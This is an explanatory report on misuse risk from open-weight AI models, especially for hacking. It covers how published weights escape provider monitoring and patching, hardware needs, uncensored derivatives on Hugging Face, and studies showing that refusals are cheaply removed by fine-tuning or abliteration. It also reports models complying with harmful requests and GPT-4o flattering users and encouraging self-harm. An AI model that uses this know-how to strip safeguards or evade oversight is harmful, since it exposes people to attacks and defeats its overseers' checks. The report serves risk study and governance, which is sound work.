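# Open-weight AI models and misuse risk: copying, modification, cost, monitoring and patching

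## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and other people use it through an app or an API (an interface that lets other programs send it requests). Both kinds can write code, and the better models can now find security flaws in software and write attacks on them. A company can watch for that kind of use of a closed model and cut people off, but it mostly can't once it has published the model, which is why discussions of AI misuse, especially hacking, treat open-weight models separately.

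### What there is to download

Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. To run a language model, a program cuts the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies those numbers by the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Somebody who has the weights and the fairly generic code that does the multiplying can run the model without the developer's servers, or even an internet connection.

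Training a model is the expensive part, and once the weights are published, anyone who downloads them gets the result for free. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has 116.8 billion weights, in a file of roughly 65 gigabytes. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years for a single chip. Running it takes one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

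Some open-weight models are so large that they need powerful server hardware, which the user must own or rent. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. It uses only about 104 billion of them at a time (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*), which greatly reduces the computation, but the machine still has to hold all the rest.

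For both hacking and programming, people mostly run a model as an agent, in which a surrounding program carries out the commands the model writes, feeds the results back to it, and lets it try again. With a downloaded model, the user controls that program too.

### One request, two settings

Developers build some safeguards against misuse into a model's weights and place others around the model. The main safeguard in the weights is refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The safeguards around the model include input and output filters, logs, identity checks and account bans. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes the same distinction and adds that anyone who has the weights can trivially disable the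 outer safeguards.

Suppose someone asks a model to write a working attack on the login server of a company they have nothing to do with.

When someone sends a harmful request to a closed model, it comes from an account, which may well be linked to a credit card. A filter may block the request before it reaches the model, or the model may refuse it. If the user words the request in a way that gets past the refusal (a jailbreak), a second filter can check the answer before the user sees it. The provider can also keep a log, so an analyst may notice a week later that the account has sent dozens of suspicious questions about login servers, close the account, and adjust the filters for everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high rate, but the provider has several chances to catch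 the request, including some after the model has answered.

Now suppose the same person types the same request into a downloaded copy. They need no account, nothing is logged, and no filters run unless they installed some. The model may well decline, because its refusal training is part of the downloaded file. But the user can try as many wordings as they like with nobody watching, and can retrain the copy until it stops declining. The downloaded copy also has the same gaps in its knowledge as the original, and to fill them the user has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

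Outer safeguards still have some use for open-weight models. A hospital or bank that builds a product on gpt-oss wants filters, and OpenAI tells such developers that they may need to add their own to match the protections of its hosted models. The UK AI Security Institute points out that filters shipped with a model also help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. They do very little against the person in the example, who won't switch them on.

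### Five control properties

The two settings differ in who controls the model, whatever the model can do. Five features of a published model matter here, and "control properties" is a convenient name for them:

- *Portability*: anyone who has the weights can copy them, move them to another machine or another country, and pass them on.
- *Modifiability*: anyone can change their copy by further training (fine-tuning) or other means, including its refusals and its skills, without asking the developer.
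- *Low cost of repeated use*: once the weights are on suitable hardware, another attempt costs only computing time, with no provider to charge a price or set a usage limit.
- *No provider monitoring*: the developer doesn't see what people ask a downloaded copy or what it answers, and so can't spot misuse or ban the user.
- *No central patching or recall*: the developer can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it or delete the old one.

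Most of this is widely accepted, including by companies that publish weights. OpenAI wrote that determined attackers could retrain gpt-oss to bypass refusals or to be better at causing harm, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last property with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

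The contrast between open and closed models isn't absolute. Some providers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, and Casper and colleagues note that several of the best-known demonstrations of tampering used this method. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. A site like Hugging Face can take down an open model, which deters casual users but doesn't remove existing copies.

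A model can also start out closed and later have its weights published. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, it offered the model only through its own apps and API, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by November 4. Until the weights came out, Moonshot could log requests, block users and change the model for everyone at once. Afterward, it could still do all of that on its own service, but not on copies people had downloaded.

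### Open-weight, open source and the case for openness

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets others change it and pass it on with few conditions. Most developers of open-weight models keep back the training data and code, so an outsider can use and alter the model but could not rebuild it. Some of these models do have standard open-source licences, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss (Apache 2.0) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (MIT), but Meta releases its Llama models under its own licence, with its own restrictions.

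There are also many steps between fully closed and fully open. Bengio and colleagues list seven:

1. Nobody outside the company can use the model (Google's Flamingo).
2. People can use it only through a particular application (the image generator Midjourney).
3. Other programs can call it through an API (Anthropic's Claude 4).
4. Customers can fine-tune it through an API (OpenAI's GPT-5).
5. Anyone can download the weights (Llama 4, or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek).
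6. The training data and code are available too, with limits on use (BLOOM, from the research project BigScience).
7. Everything is available, with no limits on use.

For misuse, the step from four to five matters most. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but somebody has to enforce it. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. They conclude that physical access to the weights is a more pressing concern than the legal terms.

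The benefits of openness come from the same properties as the risks. Because anyone can modify the weights, people can adapt a model to legal drafting, medical notes or a minority language that no large company would support. Because no provider sees the requests, an organisation can keep sensitive data on its own machines. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) names AI Sweden, Orange and Snowflake among its early partners and lists data security as one reason for hosting the models in-house. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a free download may be the only way for researchers and firms in poorer countries to work on one. Outsiders can also examine a published model much more thoroughly than a closed one, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Some of these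 gains are hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and had to infer it from open-source software in general. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits may well outweigh the added risk for a model too weak to do serious damage.

### How testers measure hacking skill

People who try to measure whether a model is too weak to do serious damage in cybersecurity rely on a few terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security. An exploit is a program or input that uses such a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. Finding a vulnerability does not automatically produce an exploit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples of both from the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an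 attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and chained them together in a way that would let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine.

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that measures what a model can do under test conditions. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks that test whether a model can discover vulnerabilities, and ExploitGym has 869 that test whether it can turn flaws into exploits within a time limit. A new model can improve much more on one than on the other. On its page for *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 77.2% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. With six hours per task on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks, more than three times the 39 that GLM-5.2 solved.

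A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to get in, look around, move from machine to machine and reach a goal, with each step depending on the last. This is closer to a real attack than a set of separate exercises, and a model that does well on those exercises can still fail on a range.

### The models, and the question

Six releases come up again and again in the debate:

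- **gpt-oss** (OpenAI, August 2025): the two models described above, and OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.
- **Claude Mythos Preview** (Anthropic, April 2026): a closed model with restricted access. Anthropic gave it to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and said it had no plans for general release.
- **GLM-5.2** (Z.ai, June 2026): open to paying subscribers on June 13, with the weights following three days later.
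- **Kimi K3** (Moonshot AI, July 2026): also 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot announced it in mid-July and set July 27 as the date for the weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* put its benchmark scores close to those of the leading American models.
- **GLM-5.3** (Z.ai, August 2026): built on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains came from further training. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).
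- **Kimi K3.1 Pro** (Moonshot AI, October 2026, weights in November): a further-trained Kimi K3. On launch day only Claude Opus 5.5 stood above it in the overall ranking of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as reported by Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot said that it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

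Anthropic and OpenAI handled the risk of misuse differently. Anthropic kept control of Mythos Preview, which was extremely good at hacking, and limited access to it. OpenAI gave up control of gpt-oss by publishing its weights, but only after its own staff had deliberately trained a version for hacking and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" cyber capability.

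The later open-weight models combine strong hacking skills with all five control properties, which makes it harder to tell how much of their misuse risk comes from those properties and how much from capability alone. People disagree about this. When GLM-5.3 came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably speed up the threat significantly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, however, said that early tests of other open-weight models suggest the alarm may exceed the threat. In Z.ai's own comparison, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, scored 83.6%. Judged on that score alone, the two models are about equally worrying. GLM-5.3 is more worrying if the control properties matter much, because it is the only one of the two that strangers can run on their own servers with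 its refusals trained away.

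## Copying, hosting and passing on a downloaded model

Running GLM-5.3 on a private server requires a copy of its weights, which Z.ai posted on Hugging Face on August 25, 2026. Eight days later, the download counter showed 94,403, according to *GLM-5.3*, a write-up by the Italian firm noze. The standard version is about 753 gigabytes. It takes about an hour and 40 minutes to download over a fast home connection (one gigabit per second), or about 17 hours over a slower one (100 megabits per second). The file fits on a one-terabyte drive, so its owner can copy it to other machines without using the internet.

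### The storage arithmetic

The size of a model file depends on how many weights there are and how precisely the file records each one:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

The division by 8 is there because a byte is eight bits. Developers often publish models at 16 bits per weight, and anyone who has the file can round the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, a step known as quantization. For GLM-5.3, 753 billion × 16 ÷ 8 comes to about 1,506 gigabytes. At 8 bits it is 753, and at 4 bits about 377. Here is the same sum for some other models, including GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai released in the same month:

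| Model | Weights | GB at 16 bits | GB at 8 bits | GB at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 234 | 117 | 58 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 321 billion | 643 | 321 | 161 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,506 | 753 | 377 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 | 2,800 | 1,400 |

Real files tend to be somewhat bigger than the formula predicts. A Hugging Face user called ressl compressed GLM-5.3 from 1,506.7 gigabytes to 465 in *GLM-5.3-NVFP4*, while the formula gives 377. The file is bigger partly because four-bit formats also store scaling factors, which turn the rounded numbers back into usable ones, and partly because ressl rounded only the "routed experts", blocks of weights of which only a few are used for any one token. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b itself, to 65 gigabytes, or about 4.5 bits per weight.

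Rounding a model's weights can make it worse, and people who have compressed GLM-5.3 report different results. *GLM-5.3-W4A8* is roughly half the size of the 8-bit release and showed no measurable drop in accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. PhalaCloud's *GLM-5.3-W4AFP8*, another 4-bit version, was measurably worse, by 0.28 nats, than the 16-bit original at predicting programming work it had not seen. If that is an average per token, as is usual, the compressed copy gave the correct next token about a quarter less probability than the original. Neither test measured hacking skill, so it's unclear how much worse a compressed copy would do on, say, a six-hour attempt to write an exploit.

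### What the file runs on

Storing the file is cheap, but running the model is harder because the machine must hold all the weights in memory at once, plus a running record of the text it is working on. This record gets large for an agent that reads long program files. According to *GLM-5.3-W4A8*, a server with eight Nvidia H20 chips and about 1,128 gigabytes of memory had room for a record of 608,000 tokens alongside the 8-bit weights, and 1.26 million once the weights were compressed to 4 bits. The price-comparison site CloudPrice, on its page for *GLM-5.3*, lists the memory needed at 16 bits as about 1,808 gigabytes, which is the size of the file plus a fifth.

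The 8-bit version of GLM-5.3 runs on one powerful server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the instructions for *GLM-5.3* from vLLM, a free program for running models. The 16-bit version needs several servers. Spheron, which sells cloud computing and so has an interest in the answer, says that eight of the older H200 chips are also enough for the 8-bit version. Starting the model is fairly easy, since vLLM's instructions include the command, and noze counted seven ways to run the model on the day the weights came out.

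A small model can fit on an ordinary laptop. The 8-billion-weight model in the table takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Most people who want to try a model choose a smaller one if they can. The two GLM-5.3 models came out together, but noze found that by September 2 people had downloaded the smaller, Flash, 441,348 times, almost five times as often as the full model.

Before frontier performance reaches hardware like this, someone has to publish weights that match the best closed models, and then the model has to fit on the hardware. Casper and colleagues cited estimates of 6 to 12 months for the first step. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The gap can be much wider on hacking tasks than on this general index.

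The second step can take days, if a very expensive desktop counts as consumer hardware. noze found that by September 2, volunteers had published GLM-5.3 in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, and in a 4-bit version for Apple's machines. The GGUF version had 74,544 downloads. A 4-bit copy needs more than 377 gigabytes of memory, which a few top-end desktops have. It may run at a tolerable speed, because the model uses only about 40 billion weights for each token. At 4 bits each, those weights take up 20 gigabytes, so a machine that reads 400 gigabytes a second from memory could produce at most about 20 tokens a second. That is fast enough for one patient user, but slow for an agent that writes hundreds of thousands of tokens per task.

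An ordinary laptop can't do any of this. Its owner has to wait until somebody trains a much smaller model that is as good, and the wait depends heavily on the task.

### Passing it on

According to noze, GLM-5.3's licence follows the standard MIT text almost word for word and allows anyone to copy, modify, distribute and sell the model. The one condition Z.ai added is that a company with revenue above $10 billion over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model as a service. Smaller companies can host the model, or a modified version of it, without asking Z.ai.

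Developers post the same model on more than one site, such as Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope. Volunteers post compressed versions, and others post versions they have retrained. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the original model's use restrictions do not reliably carry over when someone uploads a derivative.

This framework comes from Z.ai itself and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety and governance. It divides the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers:

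- *Ordinary users* don't change the weights. They run the model with existing software, and get around refusals with jailbreaks and other ready-made tricks that they find online.
- *Skilled developers* have a single machine, and use public tools for fine-tuning and for editing a model's weights directly.
- *Professional teams* have the engineers to retrain the whole model, build agents around it and tune the entire system.
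- *Well-resourced actors* have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a team that develops models.

Tse and colleagues argue that the tiers can't be assessed separately. An ordinary user can't retrain a model with 753 billion weights, but a professional team can strip its refusals and post the result, which an ordinary user can then download and run directly. The risk is therefore not limited to the top two tiers. An estimate of what it costs to remove a safeguard applies only to the first person who does it, since everyone else only has to download the modified model.

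The same reasoning applies to improvements in skill. If a team trains a model to be better at writing exploits and publishes the weights, people who could never have done the training can use the improved model too. A criminal group or a government may have good reason to keep its version private, but only one team has to publish its weights for others to get the improvement.

Developers also can't limit a public file to certain tiers of users, since anybody can download it. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers may need to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Notably, Z.ai put its name to this conclusion even though it publishes open weights itself.

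### Counting uncensored derivatives

Many people post modified versions of open-weight models, including uncensored derivatives, which are copies whose refusals someone has removed or weakened. They often do this by "abliteration", a way of editing the weights to suppress refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. Heretic is a tool that automates abliteration. AI Forensics, a group that investigates online platforms, put the total number of models on the site at over 2.9 million in the same month, so only about one in 450 had any of the three tags.

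Other counts differ quite a lot:

- *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports over 11,000 uncensored models. The researchers started from a small set of known examples and traced how models on sites like Hugging Face derive from one another and from harmful datasets, which can also turn up models without an obvious label.
- Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, got some 7,000 in November 2025 by typing "uncensored" or "abliterated" into Hugging Face's search bar.
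- NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

These figures don't show that the number fell between 2025 and 2026, because they were produced by different methods. The highest comes from the only method that doesn't rely on labels alone. NPR's tenfold increase is better evidence of growth because it follows a single label, although the technique was new in 2024 and some of the increase may come from people adopting the word.

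These numbers also don't show how many distinct models are in use. One derivative can appear on the site many times, in different sizes and formats. Noze found three versions of the ordinary GLM-5.3 in a single 4-bit format within eight days, and people repackage uncensored models in the same way. Some entries may be old, broken or barely uncensored. The 6,500 models returned by a search could be a few hundred distinct derivatives and many copies.

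Download counts don't show how many people have a model, because a company's servers may fetch the same file repeatedly, while someone who downloads it once can pass it to fifty people. Even a perfect count of copies would not show who runs them or for what purpose. Because no provider monitors their use, the only evidence is anecdotal, and nobody knows how much of the use is harmful and how much is legitimate. NPR reported that a user on a cybercrime forum wanted help getting an AI model to assist with scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives. The head of an AI security company told NPR that these models are also useful for cybersecurity research and for catching criminals, and another researcher said police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

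The counts are good evidence that uncensored models are easy to find, which the argument about tiers depends on, but they are poor evidence of how much harm the models do.

### What Hugging Face bans and removes

Hugging Face could make such models harder to find. Its content policy, as preserved in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, bans "content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content meant to generate malicious code. A version dated April 2025, which ConductAtlas captured in August 2026, also requires people to take steps before uploading to minimise the risk that others will use the content to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can remove content and suspend or close accounts.

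The word "designed" makes the policy hard to apply to a model with its refusals removed. Such a model will help with an attack on a hospital, but it will also help a security team test its own network, and the person who made it may have had neither use in mind. On a plain reading, the policy covers a model that someone built and advertised for attacks, but it is unclear whether it also covers one that simply never refuses.

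In practice, it is hard to predict which models Hugging Face will remove. Stokel-Walker found that in early October 2026 it took down a GLM-5.3 derivative whose name indicated it was for offensive cyber use. In November, the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, which users could access after accepting conditions, and was advertising an unrestricted Kimi K3.1 Pro. A different uploader's GLM-5.3 derivative, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", was also still there. Its makers claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

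A stricter policy would probably have some effect. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from offering the modified model to everybody. A takedown matters most for people who can run a model but can't modify one, and they are likely to be the largest group.

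But those people may soon find the same files elsewhere. After pressure from payment processors led the model-sharing site Civitai to ban image models that imitate real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were still up more than a week after that report. NPR reports that Heretic's developer is already preparing for the big sites to ban abliterated models, so that people can still get the tool. Image models are usually much smaller than GLM-5.3, and free hosting for a 753-gigabyte file is harder to find, but not hard enough to be a reliable safeguard.

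### Are the largest models too heavy for attackers?

The most capable open-weight models are also the biggest. Tse and colleagues write that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk from wider access is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

Their own point about tiers mostly answers the question for fine-tuning, since one team can fine-tune a model for everyone. By November 11, about a week after Moonshot's planned release date for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, someone was offering the unrestricted version that Stokel-Walker found. It may not work as advertised, but the model's size, 2.8 trillion weights, evidently didn't stop somebody from trying to modify it.

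Running the model is a more serious obstacle, because every user has to do it. Very few people own eight data-centre chips, but many companies rent them out, and a renter needs a way to pay and enough skill to follow published instructions. The rental company knows the customer is using a powerful server, but it normally doesn't read what the customer types into it.

An attacker can also pay a company to run the model instead of running it on their own hardware. CloudPrice's page on *GLM-5.3* lists several companies besides Z.ai that sell access to the model, including Fireworks AI, Novita and Together AI. Hosted access restores some of the safeguards of a closed model, because the attacker needs an account, the host can keep logs and ban users, and the original model's refusals are still in place.

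A host can also serve a model with most of its refusals removed. Abliteration.ai, an American startup, sells API access to such a version of GLM-5.3, according to Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026). Customers don't need to download the model or have the chips to run it. The company says its customers are security teams, malware analysts and people who test AI agents for banks. It also says the modified model scores 84.5% on CyberGym and solves 105 ExploitGym tasks in two hours. Z.ai published the same figures for the original, so the company may have copied them rather than tested the modified model. The service had not introduced robust identity checks, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026) reports that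 the company launched a cheaper version in October.

Criminals also sell access to models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models. Buyers may not know which model a service runs on.

The objection does hold for an attacker who wants a near-frontier model, has little money and won't let another company handle their requests. They can only run models that fit on their own machine. An attacker who can accept a weaker model, spend more money or let another company handle their requests still has a way to run one. But a company that rents them a server or hosts the model could cut them off if it noticed the misuse and chose to act.

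## Removing safeguards and adding skills by further training

People retrain downloaded models for many ordinary reasons, such as getting one to write in a company's house style. Someone who wants to misuse a model retrains it to remove its refusals or to add skills. Removing refusals is enough when a model is able to write an exploit for a flaw in a login server but refuses to. If the exploits it writes don't work, it needs training that adds skill instead.

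*Guardrails Under Test*, an article about a 2026 pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism, describes a model's capability as the upper limit on how much it can help a terrorist. How much it actually helps depends on its willingness. Removing refusals brings a model up to its limit, and adding skills raises the limit.

Removing refusals usually costs far less than adding skills, because the skills behind the refusals are already in the model. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models get most of their core knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data, and an attacker can undo it without changing anything else in the model. To add a skill, the attacker has to find good training material, which may be scarce, and train the model until it can use that material.

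Some of the best evidence for this difference comes from biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's pretraining data. The model was over 10 times more resistant to learning the material by fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after pretraining. But Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They don't know how much the need to find training data would hold an attacker back.

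It is less clear how much hacking skill an outsider could add. OpenAI trained gpt-oss for hacking, but the model stayed below the company's "High" threshold. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did much better on ExploitGym than GLM-5.2, although both were built from the same base model. This shows that the base model had a lot of room to improve. It doesn't show that a criminal group could have achieved the same, because Z.ai has the staff, data and chips of a leading developer.

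### A few examples are enough

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of how easily further training can remove a model's refusals. They used a small open-weight model, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. They fine-tuned both on 10 to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then tested them on 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 rated each answer for harm from 1 to 5.

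Further training on just ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful request. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train it to refuse. The retrained models also complied with kinds of harmful request that the ten examples did not include, so they had not just memorised those examples.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers with no harmful purpose. This weakened the refusals too, though less.

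Other researchers soon got similar results with bigger models. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Their retrained models refused about 1% of unsafe instructions, while the originals refused all of them.

Refusal training hasn't become much harder to undo since then. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which tries to make a model forget harmful knowledge. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in independent tests. The 2026 edition of the report, by Bengio and colleagues, lists the real-world effectiveness of such defences as a gap in the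 evidence.

Models are also much larger now, but that hasn't stopped people from removing their safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. The paper's own pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism, and 57% were full refusals. Two of the models, whose safety training had already been stripped out, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

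### Why refusals are fragile

Refusal training changes how a model responds to certain requests, but it leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in place. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives this as the reason that a small amount of fine-tuning, or a single edit to the weights, can remove the refusals.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside models during fine-tuning. They took models that answered almost no harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Some then answered up to 85.7% of the harmful requests. The models' other abilities suffered much less, with accuracy on a set of science questions falling by only about 10%.

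Their explanation is that pretraining gives the model an internal representation of harmful content, and refusal training connects that representation to a refusal. To test this, they measured at each layer how strongly the model favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin an answer. In the original model, the refusal signal grew through the later layers and ended up stronger than the signal for answering. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew, but the signal for answering rose earlier and went higher. The researchers then copied internal states from one version of the model into the other, layer by layer, and found that the switch between refusing and answering depended mainly on the final layer.

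Guo and colleagues also estimated how sensitive the model's outputs were to small changes in its weights. In part of the final layer, the harmless fine-tuning raised this sensitivity 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for the science questions. A small further change to the weights could therefore disrupt the refusals while barely affecting the science answers.

If this explanation is right, refusals should also be easy to restore, and a few safety examples did restore them. Even without any change to the weights, a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the rate of harmful answers by 50%. Neither method should have worked so well if the model had lost its ability to recognise a harmful request.

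According to an older explanation, training on harmless data weakens safeguards because a few of the examples happen to push the weights against the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing the examples that conflicted most with the safety training, those that conflicted least, and a random set. All three did about the same amount of damage, so screening the data would not have helped much.

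### Losing safeguards by accident

A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on medical notes could therefore unintentionally make the model less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens and how predictable it is in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral AI, on the instruction-following datasets Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed (the number that sets the computer's random choices), and tested the fine-tuned models on 440 unsafe requests.

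Every combination of model and data produced a substantial increase in harmful compliance, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance differences between training runs. After four passes through the Dolly data, one copy of the Meta model complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. A company that tests one fine-tuned model and finds it acceptable can't assume that another model trained on the same data will be as good.

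Fraser and colleagues also had the Meta model write its own answers to the same questions, then trained it on those answers. This weakened its refusals far less, which suggests that the damage comes mostly from new material rather than from fine-tuning itself. But people usually fine-tune a model because they have new material. The compliance rates probably overstate the danger a little, because the automatic grader that produced them counted some essentially harmless answers as compliance.

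A company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals through fine-tuning may publish its version or offer it through an API, and someone with worse intentions can then use it. A search for "uncensored" won't find the model, because the company won't have labelled it that way. Tse and colleagues list this weakening as an accident risk. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model has to test its refusals again, because the original developer's results may no longer apply.

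### The safety gap

The safety gap measures how much dangerous capability a model's safeguards are holding back:

safety gap = dangerous capability without safeguards − dangerous capability with safeguards

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define dangerous capability here as the ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The direct way to measure it would be to ask dangerous questions and have experts check the answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one would itself be risky. They used an estimate instead:

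dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that it answers. To measure accuracy, the researchers took the model's most probable option as its answer, so that refusals wouldn't lower the score.

They applied this to Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning and, on all but the 405-billion-weight model, also by editing the weights directly. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful biology requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for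 the largest.

Because accuracy stays the same, the formula becomes simpler:

safety gap ≈ accuracy × (compliance after removal − compliance before)

Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama. The gap is then 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the smallest, and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest. These compliance rates are illustrative, but the measured gap also grew with size in both model families, because the larger models knew more but had refused to answer.

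Someone who tested only the original models would have missed this. Most of them scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so the largest looked about as safe as the smallest.

A stripped model may be somewhat worse than the original in other ways. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although larger models lost less. Direct editing barely changed scores. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that the results of stripping are uncertain for the largest models and that performance can suffer. Abliteration.ai's stripped GLM-5.3 may therefore fall short of the scores the company advertises.

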